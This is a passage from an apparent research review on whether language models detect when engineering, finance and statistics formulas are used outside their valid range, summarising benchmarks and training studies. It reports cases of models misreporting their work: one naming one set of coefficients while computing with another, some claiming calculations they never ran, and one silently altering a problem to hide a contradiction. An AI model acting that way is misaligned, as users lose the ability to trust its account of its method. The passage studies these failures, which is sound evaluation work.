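Most misuse of engineering formulas is less extreme than this, because the structure can carry its load and a right answer exists. The earlier study included 25 such problems, in which a textbook shortcut treats two kinds of behaviour that act together, such as elastic and plastic bending, as if they were separate. Models in the middle of the ranking mostly made recognisable shortcut errors. For a thin curved strip pushed until it snaps through, one shortcut predicts the snapping force to within 0.3% but gets the bending moment at the clamp wrong by 68%.

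The slender column is a more familiar case. Euler's formula gives the load at which a straight column bows sideways,

$$P_E=\frac{\pi^2EI}{L^2}$$

where E is the stiffness of the steel, L the length and I the second moment of area, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. The formula assumes that the column is perfectly straight, free of internal stress and elastic throughout.

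*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such a column to demonstrate a system that estimates the probability of structural failure from a description in plain English. The column is 3 m long, with E = 200,000 MPa and I = 8.33 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴. The paper doesn't give the shape of the section or the strength of the steel, but we can assume a solid square bar 100 mm across, which has that value of I, made of ordinary steel that yields at 250 MPa.

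Euler's formula then gives about 1,830 kN, or a stress of 183 MPa. That is below the yield stress, so an ideal column would indeed buckle before it yielded. Real columns are slightly crooked and contain stresses left over from manufacture, so parts of them yield early. Steel codes allow for this with an empirical curve. In the American code, AISC 360, the stress at failure is

$$F=0.658^{\,F_y/F_e}\,F_y$$

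as long as the yield stress F_y is no more than 2.25 times the Euler stress F_e. Beyond that ratio, the code uses 0.877F_e. For the 3 m column F is 141 MPa, which gives a strength of about 1,410 kN before any safety factor. Euler's formula is 30% too high by this standard.

The control parameter is F_y/F_e, and the same bar at other lengths shows the formula moving in and out of its range:

| Length | F_y/F_e | Euler's formula | Code curve | Euler too high by |
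|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.34 | 7,310 kN | 2,170 kN | 237% |
| 3 m | 1.37 | 1,830 kN | 1,410 kN | 30% |
| 5 m | 3.80 | 658 kN | 577 kN | 14% |

At 1.5 m the formula gives nearly three times the 2,500 kN at which the whole section yields.

The difference in strength produces a proportionally larger difference in the probability of failure. In the example, the load has a mean of 1,000 kN and a standard deviation of 200 kN, and follows a distribution often used for extreme loads. It would exceed a column strength of exactly 1,830 kN about 0.3% of the time, and a strength of 1,410 kN about 4% of the time.

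Jeon and colleagues' system, which also lets the strength vary, calculates a failure probability of 0.39%. Its three caveats cover the method of calculation, possible links between the variables and the choice of load distribution, but not yielding or crookedness. The user asked for a check against Euler buckling and supplied the formula, so this omission isn't a measured failure of the model. A careful engineer would still have asked for the cross-section and the yield stress, which are needed to tell whether the formula applies.

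The study's accuracy test could not have caught the omission, because the reference answer for this column uses the same formula. Other engineering benchmarks also focus on results. Yang and Wang list EngiBench, a general engineering benchmark, among tests of whether models can solve problems rather than reject impossible ones. CFDLLMBench, a set of fluid-dynamics tasks, scores whether simulation code runs, converges and gives an accurate solution. A high score on either is little evidence that a model checks the assumptions behind its calculations.

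A quick way to estimate a failure probability is to replace the curved boundary between safe and failing conditions with a flat one. Jeon and colleagues tested whether language models could tell from a problem statement when this is accurate enough. In six of the test problems, failures were reasonably common and the flat boundary was too inaccurate, so the model should have chosen random sampling. Of two small open models from the Gemma 4 family, the smaller chose sampling for none of the six and the larger for two, although their instructions explained when the flat boundary fails. Training the smaller model on 150 examples raised its score to four, an encouraging result, but six problems are too few to make it firm. The trained model still chose the flat boundary for a bridge girder whose actual boundary was strongly curved, and the system reported a failure probability of 0.12% when the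 reference value was 2.3%.

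## Finance and statistics: large moves and unmet conditions

When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value, and investors often estimate the loss with the duration rule. It multiplies the rise in a bond's yield, the annual return it offers at its current price, by the bond's duration. For a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at the end, the duration is the number of years left if interest compounds continuously. If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond rises by 0.1 percentage points, the rule predicts a loss of 3.0%, which is nearly exact. If the yield rises by 3 points, the rule predicts a loss of 90%, but the true loss is 59.3%.

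### Where the duration rule fails

With T years left and a yield of y, the bond's price is proportional to e^(−yT). If the yield rises by Δy, the fraction of the price lost is

$$1-e^{-x}=x-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{x^3}{6}-\dots,\qquad x=T\,\Delta y$$

The duration rule keeps only the first term, x, which is also its control parameter. Investors who want more accuracy add the second term, a correction called convexity.

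| Rise in yield | x | Loss by the duration rule | Loss with convexity | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.03 | 3.0% | 2.96% | 2.96% |
| 1 point | 0.30 | 30% | 25.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 points | 0.60 | 60% | 42.0% | 45.1% |
| 3 points | 0.90 | 90% | 49.5% | 59.3% |
| 4 points | 1.20 | 120% | 48.0% | 69.9% |

For rises beyond about 3.3 points, the duration rule predicts a negative price, which is impossible, so a careful reader will notice that something is wrong. Adding the convexity term removes that clue, because the predicted loss then never exceeds 50%. The predicted loss is also smaller for a 4-point rise than for a 3-point rise. As with the Hubbard dimer, adding the next term can therefore backfire, here by making a wrong answer look much more believable.

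The accuracy of the duration rule depends on the change in yield multiplied by the time left to maturity, though textbooks say the rule holds for "small" changes in yield. A 3-percentage-point rise lowers the price of a two-year bond by 5.8%, and the rule gives 6.0%.

The bond would make a good item for a matched test. The rule overstates the loss by a fraction of about x/2, as the linear formula does for carbon dioxide's forcing. With the margins that Ran and colleagues used, in-regime problems would need rises below about 0.13 points, and out-of-regime problems would need rises of at least 1 point. But the exact formula takes only one line so, as with the pendulum, a right answer wouldn't show that the model had checked whether the rule held.

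### What Black–Scholes assumes

An option is the right to buy something (a call) or sell it (a put) at a fixed price, the strike. The Black–Scholes formula gives the value of a call as

$$C=S\,\Phi(d_1)-Ke^{-rT}\,\Phi(d_2),\qquad d_1=\frac{\ln(S/K)+(r+\sigma^2/2)T}{\sigma\sqrt T},\qquad d_2=d_1-\sigma\sqrt T$$

where S is the stock price, K the strike, T the time to expiry, r the interest rate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The volatility σ measures how much the stock's price fluctuates.

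Huang, Cheng and Lu (2026), in *Learning to Detect Symbolic Failure*, list several of the formula's assumptions and how real markets break them. *Can Machine Learning Algorithms Outperform Traditional Models for Option Pricing?* (2025) adds continuous trading. Each assumption has at least one visible sign of failure:

| Assumption | Observable sign that it fails |
|---|---|
| Volatility is constant | Options on the same stock with different strikes imply different volatilities |
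| The stock price never jumps | The stock opens far from its last close after an earnings report |
| Trading is free | Buyers pay more than sellers receive, by 1–3% for options on Apple and about 7% for Tesla |
| Traders can adjust positions at any moment | The exchange closes overnight |
| Holders can exercise only at expiry | The contract allows early exercise |
| The stock pays no dividend | The company has announced one that falls before expiry |
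| The interest rate is constant | Short-term rates change before expiry |

Some of these signs are almost always present. Huang and colleagues compared 2.6 million option prices with the formula. Only about one in twenty of the options with a formula price traded within 10% of it. They call the 10% threshold arbitrary, and the result also depends on the volatility put into the formula.

Traders still use Black–Scholes, mostly in reverse. They find the volatility that makes the formula match an option's market price, and quote that volatility. Used this way, the formula fits each price by construction. A useful warning from a model would therefore mention something specific to the option, such as an earnings report due before it expires, rather than only repeat that Black–Scholes assumes constant volatility.

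Option traders also use an approximation much like duration and convexity. Delta is the change in an option's value per dollar of change in the stock, and gamma is how fast delta changes. Suppose a call has one day left and a strike of $100, with the stock at $100, volatility of 50% and no interest. If the stock jumps by 1%, the approximation gives a gain of $0.58 on the option, which matches the Black-Scholes formula. For a 10% jump, the approximation gives $12.67, but the formula gives $8.96.

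Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) probably ran into this problem in *LiveOption* when they split language models' options-trading profits into parts due to delta, gamma and the other sensitivities known as the Greeks. For trades around earnings reports, gamma appeared to earn one model, Qwen3-235B, an average of $32,689 per case. An unexplained remainder of −$31,340 cancelled nearly all of that, and the model actually lost about $860. For options that expired the same day, the remainders were only $7 to $32.

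### What tests in finance measure

No published test appears to measure whether a language model notices that the duration rule, Black–Scholes or value at risk (an estimate of how large a loss could be) no longer holds. The evidence in finance is indirect because most studies grade the final result, which may be right or wrong for many other reasons.

*QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 660 questions about financial knowledge, 855 calculations and 60 tasks that involved coding a trading strategy. GPT-5 did best on the calculations with 55.0%, compared with 89% for human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored up to 90.8% on the knowledge questions, close to the experts' 91.8%. These models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

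The marking covers only the final answer or, for code, whether the strategy runs and how closely its returns match a reference. One of the published examples uses the duration rule. Models recalled the formula but had trouble with rounding and with matching the result to an answer option. A model could score full marks on such a question without checking whether the change in yield was small.

LiveOption scores models on their returns and trading behaviour. Luo and colleagues had eight models trade on 2025 market data in three ways: adding options to a holding of shares, betting on earnings reports and trading options that expire the same day. Every model's median return was negative in the last two tasks. Chance and trading costs also affect returns, so a loss doesn't show that a model misused a formula.

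In one of their more relevant follow-up experiments, they withheld the Greeks and some of the price history. DeepSeek V4 Flash then made no trades in 23 of 24 sessions, although it had traded in all of them before. It may have recognised that it lacked the information to trade safely, but the experiment changed two inputs at once and doesn't show why the model stopped.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), who work at Spain's securities regulator, looked at reasoning as well as returns in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score 35 Spanish stocks each month from April 2025 to January 2026, then bet on the five highest-scoring stocks and against the five lowest. When the models were asked a simple question, the portfolio beat the market by an average of 0.35% a month, which could easily be chance. The average rose to 2.2% with detailed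 instructions and to 3.0% when a person corrected the models' work. Ten months is a short record, and the 3.0% partly reflects the person's corrections.

The reasoning failures they list include misapplied formulas, such as judging earnings growth from a single year's figure. In another case, a model flagged a company's return on equity as wrong and then kept using it, much as Opus 5 reported overloaded beams and still marked them "solved". The authors give no error rates. They also count it as a mistake to treat a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, because it can mean that a stock is cheap. But it can also mean that investors expect profits to fall, so a marker who always applies this rule may penalise a model that has identified an exception.

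Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) come closest to a direct test in *VerifiQuant*. They wrote finance questions that shouldn't be answered with a single unqualified number because an input is missing, a value breaks a stated limit, a convention is unclear or the request is out of scope. Even with a checklist of these problems in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a number for 27.5% of the questions. It named the right problem in 65.4% of cases but took the matching action in only 55.8%.

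Ko and colleagues then split the work into stages. The model chooses a formula and fills in its inputs, and ordinary code checks those inputs against limits written in advance. Numbers given in error fell to 10.4%, but the system answered only 84% of 250 sound questions. The limits can also be quite basic. In their loan example, the check catches an interest rate entered as 6 instead of 0.06, which is a typing error rather than an approximation used outside its range.

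*RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) covers changes of condition more directly. In one example, a bank holds $50 million of easily sold assets against expected outflows of $45 million, a ratio of 111%. A downgrade then disqualifies $8 million of the assets, and the ratio drops to 93%. The best models solved 80% to 90% of the 205 tasks. Some tasks deliberately leave out information and require the model to say what is missing, but the overall score combines these with ordinary calculations, so it doesn't measure how often models notice a failed assumption.

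### Conditions that data can reveal

Statistics offers better tests, because a dataset often shows whether a method's conditions hold. Many simple methods assume independent observations. Suppose a trial compares two treatments in 40 hospitals with m = 20 patients each, and all the patients in a hospital get the same treatment. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results, and a number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how similar. The variance of the estimated effect is then larger than the simple formula gives, by a factor of

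$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The second term is the control parameter, and anyone with the data can estimate ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the 800 patients provide only as much information as 276 independent ones. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatments were equally good. In this trial, a p-value of 0.02 from the simple formula would be about 0.17 after correction, so the result would no longer be statistically significant.

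StatQA, a test from 2024, asked models to pick a suitable statistical method from a list but not to run it. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. The model gets a question, a dataset and a description of the data. It must choose a method, write and run the code, and report a p-value and a conclusion. Some datasets contain outliers or groups of related observations that make the obvious method misleading.

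In one task, GPT-5.4 had to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. It noticed a few extreme points but still fitted a straight line, and those points produced a highly significant result. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, shows no significant link.

Miao and colleagues classed 222 tasks as hard, either because the method needs careful checking of assumptions or because they had added faults to the data. They scored the conclusion alone, and then the conclusion together with a p-value close to the reference:

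| Model | Conclusion, easy | Conclusion, hard | With p-value, easy | With p-value, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 46.8% | 54.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 37.5% | 36.3% | 13.2% |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0% | 63.4% | 65.7% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 51.5% | 41.4% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 33.0% |

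Random guessing would get 50% because only two conclusions are possible, and GPT-5.4's 58% on the hard tasks is not much better. The stricter score also has a weakness, because the reference uses one method when several may be defensible for the same data.

Miao and colleagues classified one attempt at every task for the smaller pair of models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B chose the wrong statistical method in 50 of 425 attempts (11.8%), and Fisher-R1-7B, the same model after training, did so in 29 (6.8%). But 185 of the untrained model's attempts broke down for operational reasons, compared with 36 after training. Without those attempts, the rate of wrong methods fell from 21% to 7%. Miao and colleagues don't count how often a model skipped a check. Their closest figure is that 65 of Fisher-R1-7B's 213 remaining failures came from mishandling faulty data.

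### How Fisher-R1 learned to choose a test

Miao and colleagues trained Fisher-R1 on 8,642 artificial tasks covering 27 statistical methods. For each one, a program generates a dataset that suits a known method and runs that method to produce the answer key. Training had two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each follows five steps: a first look at the data, a closer look, a check of the candidate method's assumptions, the choice of method and analysis, and the conclusion.
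2. In reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each task and received a score for each. Closeness to the correct p-value made up 90% of the score and the right conclusion 10%.

The score doesn't depend on whether the model checked anything. Miao and colleagues expected an unsuitable method to lower the score by producing the wrong p-value, but this works only in part. In one training task, about the response times of two groups of servers, the right test gives p = 0.018 and a common but unsuitable one gives p = 0.071. The unsuitable test leads to the wrong conclusion at the usual threshold of 0.05, but by the scoring formula it would still earn about half of the full reward.

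Both training stages raised the 7B model's stricter score on the hard tasks. It was 13.2% before training, 14.3% after training on the worked analyses alone, 25.2% after reinforcement learning alone, and 30.6% after both. Fine-tuning on StatQA's data instead gave 21.2%. The study didn't include a model trained without the assumption-checking step, so we can't tell how much that step contributed.

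Some gains do suggest better choices of method. On tasks that need a rank correlation, the kind of test GPT-5.4 failed to use for the tumours, the 7B model went from 7 correct answers out of 55 to 42. On datasets with added faults, it improved only from 12% to 23%. The training set had just 60 task variants with missing or extreme values, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

Fisher-R1-14B roughly matched GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. Its lead of 2.5 points on the hard tasks is small, given that each model's score varied by about 1.6 points between runs.

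### Warning about a move that hasn't happened

Whether an approximation of a bond's risk holds depends on how far yields move, but a question usually can't include that because nobody knows it in advance. By contrast, a pendulum question gives the angle, and a dataset contains the outliers. To warn the user about a bond approximation, a model therefore has to rely on past data or a stated scenario.

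A bank's 99% daily value at risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language models in markets, notes that such measures assume a stable distribution of returns and known correlations. If the bank also assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, and volatility then doubles, losses will exceed the stated figure on about 12% of days. The bank's records would soon show this, because a year of 250 trading days should include ten or more such losses only about once in 4,000 years if the estimate is right and the days are independent. A model with access to those records could count these days to support a warning.

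Where there is no such record, the model can still state how large a move its answer holds for, without having to predict the move. For the 30-year bond, it might write that the duration rule is accurate to about 1% of the price for a rise of up to half a point, and that a 3-point rise would lower the price by 59%.

Scenarios are harder to grade than numbers because experts also disagree about assumptions. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took financial models that different analysts had built for the same company and graded them against one another. The median score was only 0.33. They also found that AI agents are much better at building such models than at working out the assumptions behind them. A grader should therefore accept any reasonable scenario and check whether the limit the language model gives follows from it.

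## Whether models state and check their assumptions

A user can rely on a stated limit, like the one for the 30-year bond, only if the model describes its own calculation accurately. Some models change the problem without telling the user, and some name one method while using another. When a user asks directly whether a formula holds, the model's verdict can be better than chance and still not affect its answer to the problem.

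### Changing the problem to save the answer

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, follow a model through a problem about a ball. A spring sends the ball along a horizontal rail from A to B. From there it slides down a quarter-circle of radius R to a point O, into a region with a uniform electric field E. The model went wrong in three steps:

1. It wrote that B is higher than A by R, although the question says that the rail is horizontal.
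2. It put this height into a faulty energy equation and found that the square of the ball's speed at O was −gR.
3. It set E to zero, which removed the contradiction, and carried on.

The second step gives a negative value for the square of the speed, which is impossible for a real speed, so something earlier must be wrong. The model changed the problem to one without a field instead of going back to look for the mistake. Yang and colleagues call this "modeling drift".

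For a ball of mass m and charge q, ignoring the electric field is a good approximation if the electric force is much smaller than the ball's weight, so that qE/mg is far below 1. But the model dropped the field to get rid of an impossible result, which is not evidence that the field is weak.

One example doesn't show how often this happens, but Yang and colleagues present it as typical of a model before their training, which rewards setting a problem up correctly. They also point to CMT-Benchmark, one of the six physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues corrected. On that benchmark, models silently added assumptions to turn hard problems into familiar ones, usually a conservation law that the question hadn't given.

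Changing a problem does less harm if the model says so, because the reader can then object. Fable 5.1, for example, said it was setting aside a gauge reading that contradicted the rest of a beam problem. Readers can look for unstated changes by checking whether the answer leaves out any quantities given in the question, such as the electric field, or the 90° in the pendulum question if the model replies "2.01 seconds". An unused quantity is only a reason to look closer, though. Ran and colleagues also include everything the replacement formula needs in problems where the approximation holds, so a correct solution to one of those may leave some of the data unused.

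### Naming one method and using another

Even when a model does name its method, the name may be wrong. Ran, Ma and colleagues describe a problem about pollution from a plant called the Dogpatch Skunk Works. The usual approach is the Gaussian plume model, which treats the pollution as spreading in a bell shape to the sides and vertically. At ground level, directly downwind, the concentration is

$$C=\frac{Q}{\pi u\,\sigma_y\sigma_z}\,e^{-h^2/2\sigma_z^2}$$

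where Q is the emission rate, u the wind speed and h the height of the release. The widths σ_y and σ_z depend on the distance and on how turbulent the air is. Meteorologists sort turbulence into classes from A, very unstable, to F, stable. They also have more than one set of coefficients for the widths. The question specified a "totally overcast night" and told the model to use the Pasquill–Gifford coefficients in Turner's version.

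Sixteen configurations tried the problem three times each, and only 2 of the 48 attempts succeeded. The failures took several forms:

- GPT-5.5, with thinking on, wrote that it had used Turner's coefficients but calculated with a different set, due to Briggs. The rest of its solution was correct.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro chose class F because it was night. That rule suits clear nights, when the ground loses heat quickly. Cloud slows the cooling, so the right class for an overcast night is D, neutral.
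- Qwen3.5-397B used a garbled version of a Briggs formula. The original is σ_y = 0.08x/√(1 + 0.0001x), with the distance x in metres, and the model computed 0.08x^0.90. One kilometre downwind this gives a width of 40 m instead of 76 m, which by itself nearly doubles the concentration.

GPT-5.5's error is the hardest for a user to catch because the answer appears to follow the instruction. The user would have to compare the numbers in the code with Turner's. The misstatement may not have been deliberate, since the model could have recalled Turner's name but Briggs's formulas. Ran, Ma and colleagues use the problem as an illustration and exclude it from their statistics on the limits of frontier models, so it shows that such mismatches occur but not how often.

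Similar mismatches appeared elsewhere. In one trap, a model's notes correctly described a heat flux as an average over a layer, but its code used the number as the flux at the surface. In the most serious cases, a model claimed to have run a calculation that it had not run. A search for such claims found ten confirmed cases, eight from two climate-specific ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen3.6-27B. It found none from frontier models, but it covered only certain phrasings and excluded the models' reasoning before the answer.

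Graders should therefore give credit for a stated assumption, such as "assuming small oscillations" or "using Turner's coefficients", only if the calculation is consistent with it.

### When the question contains the false premise

A larger body of research tests whether models object to a false or missing premise in the question itself. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports in its subtitle that "reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions", but the models it covered are now old.

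The next generation of models performed similarly. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports on SOOHAK, a benchmark on which models confidently "solved" problems that have no solution. The models included Gemini 3 Pro, versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 30%, 26% and 10% on the benchmark's solvable research-level problems. A model that can't solve most of the solvable problems at that level will have difficulty recognising which problems have no solution.

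Newer models do much better in mathematics. BrokenArXiv, part of the MathArena evaluation platform, gives models plausible but false statements to prove. According to its instructions for choosing new items, included in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), models have become "incredibly good at refuting the false statements". The organisers now accept only statements that were essentially open problems until recently. They also require each false statement to come with its true negation, which, like an in-regime problem, exposes a model that rejects everything. The remark about refuting isn't a score, but it fits the engineering results, in which Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible design and accepted every possible one.

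These tests are only indirect evidence about approximations, because a model could be excellent at checking a user's claims without checking its own assumptions as carefully. In BrokenArXiv, the model has to prove a false claim, so it can hardly avoid examining that claim. In the pendulum question, everything the user says is true, and the model introduces the false assumption that the swing is small when it chooses the standard formula.

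### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty" among the section headings of the February 2025 version. Both are guidelines, which rank below developer and user instructions in the order of authority given in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), so a user who writes "just give me the number" can presumably override them.

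In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals". This is about misunderstanding what the user wants, not using a formula outside its range. A separate passage covers mistakes in carrying out a task, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, and lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce their impact. This is closer to the pendulum case, but a model that hasn't noticed the large angle would have no reason to express uncertainty.

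OpenAI says an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The small-angle assumption for a 90° swing is arguably an unsupported premise, but the model introduces it, not the user.

The Model Spec is weak evidence of what models do, because OpenAI describes it as a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". A tester can use it to decide what counts as a good answer, but still has to measure how often the model gives one.

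### Measuring a model's verdicts

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell that a formula fails is to ask. Two rates summarise its verdicts:

$$H=\frac{\text{out-of-regime problems judged invalid}}{\text{all out-of-regime problems}},\qquad F=\frac{\text{in-regime problems judged invalid}}{\text{all in-regime problems}}$$

Discrimination is the hit rate (H) minus the false-alarm rate (F). A model that always outputs "invalid" has an H of 100%, but its F is also 100%, so its discrimination is zero. Discrimination is also zero for a model that never outputs "invalid".

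Ran and colleagues asked models to judge whether the standard formula was valid as part of their answers on the 72 mechanisms. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with thinking off, judged the formula invalid on 32% of the out-of-regime problems and 6% of the in-regime ones, a difference of 26.5 points (interval 16.5 to 37.4). The researchers had decided beforehand to count a model as able to detect the formula's limits if the difference was at least 20 points and its interval was above zero. DeepSeek V4 Flash met both conditions.

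It still missed 68% of the cases where the formula failed. How useful its verdicts would be in practice also depends on how common such cases are. If H and F stayed the same, a user would see this:

| Share of problems that are out-of-regime | "Invalid" verdicts that are right | Problems judged valid that are really out-of-regime |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 42% |
| 10% | 37% | 7% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.7% |

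The first row is like a matched test, with equal numbers of problems where the formula holds and where it fails. The lower rows are more realistic, because in everyday work most people probably use a formula within its range most of the time. If the formula fails in 10% of cases, nearly two out of three warnings would be false alarms, and the absence of a warning would lower the chance of failure only from 10% to 7%.

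### A correct verdict and the wrong formula

DeepSeek V4 Flash's wrong answers to out-of-regime problems were about as likely to be standard-formula errors whether it had judged the formula valid or invalid. Ran and colleagues found that these errors made up 53% of its wrong answers when it had judged the formula invalid and 52% when it had judged it valid. Such errors match the result the standard formula gives, so the model may have used a formula it had just rejected.

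The comparison leaves out problems that the model got right, so if a verdict of "invalid" sometimes led it to switch to the correct formula, neither percentage includes those successes. A separate experiment measured the effect on accuracy directly, using three models with thinking off and 425 out-of-regime problems for each.

The model first had to say only whether the standard treatment held for the stated values, then solved the problem in a second round. If it had said that the treatment did not hold, one version of the second prompt repeated that answer and included an instruction to solve the problem accordingly, while another only asked for a solution. Overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two versions.

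Part of the reason is that the models rarely judged the formula invalid. Qwen3-8B did so on 1.6% of the problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 13.4% and Qwen3.5-9B on 18.1%, so even a perfect response to every reminder could have raised DeepSeek's score by only about 13 points. The reminder also had no clear effect on the problems that received it. Accuracy on those problems rose by 2.5 points for DeepSeek (−1.9 to 8.4) and fell by 6.0 for Qwen3.5-9B (−26.9 to 14.7). The interval for Qwen3.5-9B is wide enough to include both a large drop and a large gain.

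DeepSeek's 13.4% is also well below the 32% it reached when it gave its verdict with its answer. The two figures come from different sets of problems, and the separate question covered only out-of-regime problems, so F is unknown and we can't compare discrimination. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model judges better when judging is its only task.

The feasibility-only question about beams and disks did help Opus 5, but Opus 5 is a stronger model, and the question named the possible failure (collapse or bursting). The question "Does the standard treatment hold?" leaves the model to work out which quantity might be too large. This difference in wording may matter more than whether the question is asked separately.

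### Prompts that supply knowledge

Ran and colleagues tried several other additions to the prompt. The experiments used different sets of problems, so the sizes of the effects are only roughly comparable:

| Addition to the prompt | Model | Effect on out-of-regime accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying that the standard treatment fails | All those tested | 0.7 to 8.4 points of the loss recovered |
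| A reminder of the model's own "invalid" verdict | Three models | Less than 1 point |
| An instruction to recall the relevant formulas first | Qwen3-8B | +1.4 points (−5.2 to 8.1) |
| An instruction to recall the relevant formulas first | Qwen3.5-9B | +11.3 points (4.9 to 18.4) |
| A handbook of 60 formulas, including the right one | DeepSeek V4 Flash | From 23% to 54% |
| The right formula alone | DeepSeek V4 Flash | From 23% to 97% |

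The last two rows cover 17 mechanisms with 20 problems each, again with thinking off. They show how large an effect a prompt can have when it contains knowledge the model would otherwise have to produce. The instruction to recall formulas adds no such knowledge, yet it helped Qwen3.5-9B. The model must therefore have already been able to recall at least some of the formulas, unless it improved only because it could reason more before answering.

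A more elaborate prompt has improved accuracy on much easier problems. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into three requests. The model first lists the assumptions it needs, without solving anything. It then labels each one as supported by the question or missing. Finally, it solves the problem using only the supported assumptions. If a critical assumption is missing, it gives a conditional answer or explains why an exact answer is impossible. Accuracy rose by up to 30% on GSM8K and 45% on MultiArith, two collections of school-level word problems.

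The method probably wouldn't help as much with approximations. The labelling prompt tells the model to use only the question and "not introduce external knowledge", but the range in which a formula holds is external knowledge. The pendulum question, for example, specifies an angle of 90° but not whether that counts as small. The method also can't catch an assumption that the model never lists. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that no unsupported assumption can get through if the labels are always right, but the hit rate is only 32%.

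### Does the model miss the limit or lack the formula?

A plain warning had little effect, which suggests that the bigger obstacle for these models is producing the replacement formula. They also often fail to notice when the standard formula no longer holds. In its verdicts, DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted the standard formula in about two-thirds of the cases where that formula failed. Not having a replacement would explain why even a correct verdict has so little effect on the answer. A model that rejects the linear formula for carbon dioxide but can't produce the logarithmic one may use the linear formula anyway, because it still has to give an answer.

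The handbook result is harder to explain by a missing formula alone, because DeepSeek V4 Flash had the right formula in its prompt and still failed on 46% of the problems. Giving it the single formula improved on no help by 74 points. Having the formula somewhere in the prompt accounts for 31 of those points, and being told which one to use accounts for the other 43. A user who writes "use this formula" provides the formula and has also decided that the standard one won't work.

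The most likely explanation is that a model must both realise that it needs a different formula and have that formula available. A warning helps only with the first, a handbook mainly with the second, and the single formula with both. This would explain why the warning achieved little, the handbook a fair amount and the single formula almost everything.

Thinking could reduce these failures because it gives the model time to try several formulas. With thinking on, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 97% on the regime traps, but nobody has published results for the handbook or verdict experiments. Frontier models will probably fail less often than these percentages suggest.

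### A procedure for users

Someone who wants to rely on a model's calculation can take four steps. The evidence for them is uneven.

1. Ask for the control parameter and its value. For the pendulum, the request might be "Which quantity decides whether this formula is accurate, and how large is it here?" A good reply gives the amplitude as 1.57 radians and estimates the error at θ²/16, or about 15%. None of the studies above tested this request for approximations. Its main advantage is that it produces a number the user can check. In the engineering test, most models also calculated a structure's limit correctly when that was all they had to do.

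2. Ask about validity in a separate question, and state the tolerance. The evidence conflicts. Separate questions worked very well for beams and disks and poorly for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the mechanisms. It seems sensible to name the possible failure, as in "Is 90° small enough for this formula to be within 1%?", but no study has compared specific and general wordings. A reply that the formula is valid should not settle the matter.

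3. Supply the formula or a reference. This step has the strongest evidence, although the figures come from one model, 17 mechanisms and thinking off. One formula is better than a long list. Users who don't know which formula they need can still paste in the relevant page of a textbook, which should help somewhat. Afterwards, they should check that the calculation really uses what they supplied, given what GPT-5.5 did with Turner's coefficients.

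4. Recompute the answer by a fuller method. A model can write a short program that follows the pendulum from 90° in small steps of time, using φ″ = −(g/L) sin φ, and measures the period. The result is 2.37 seconds, and the gap between that and 2.01 shows directly how far off the standard formula is. This needs only the original equation, so it can help even when neither the user nor the model knows the replacement formula. No one has measured how often such a request rescues a wrong answer. The second method must also drop the assumption in question, because two calculations that share a false assumption can agree perfectly. The reference answer for Jeon and colleagues' steel column had this flaw.

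## What training on right answers teaches

Ran and colleagues tried to train small open models to produce the right formula without being given it in the prompt, mainly by rewarding right answers. The models became much more accurate, but they also became worse at judging whether the standard formula held for the mechanisms they had learned this way.

### How the answer reward works

For each problem, the model writes eight programs. A checker runs them and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm, called DAPO, then compares each reward r with the others in the group:

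$$A=\frac{r-\bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Training makes programs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one program in eight is right, its A is +2.47 and each wrong program's is −0.35.

If all eight are wrong, r equals r̄ for every program and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight are right. DAPO discards such groups and draws others in their place. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt therefore learns from it only when the group is mixed, which has probability

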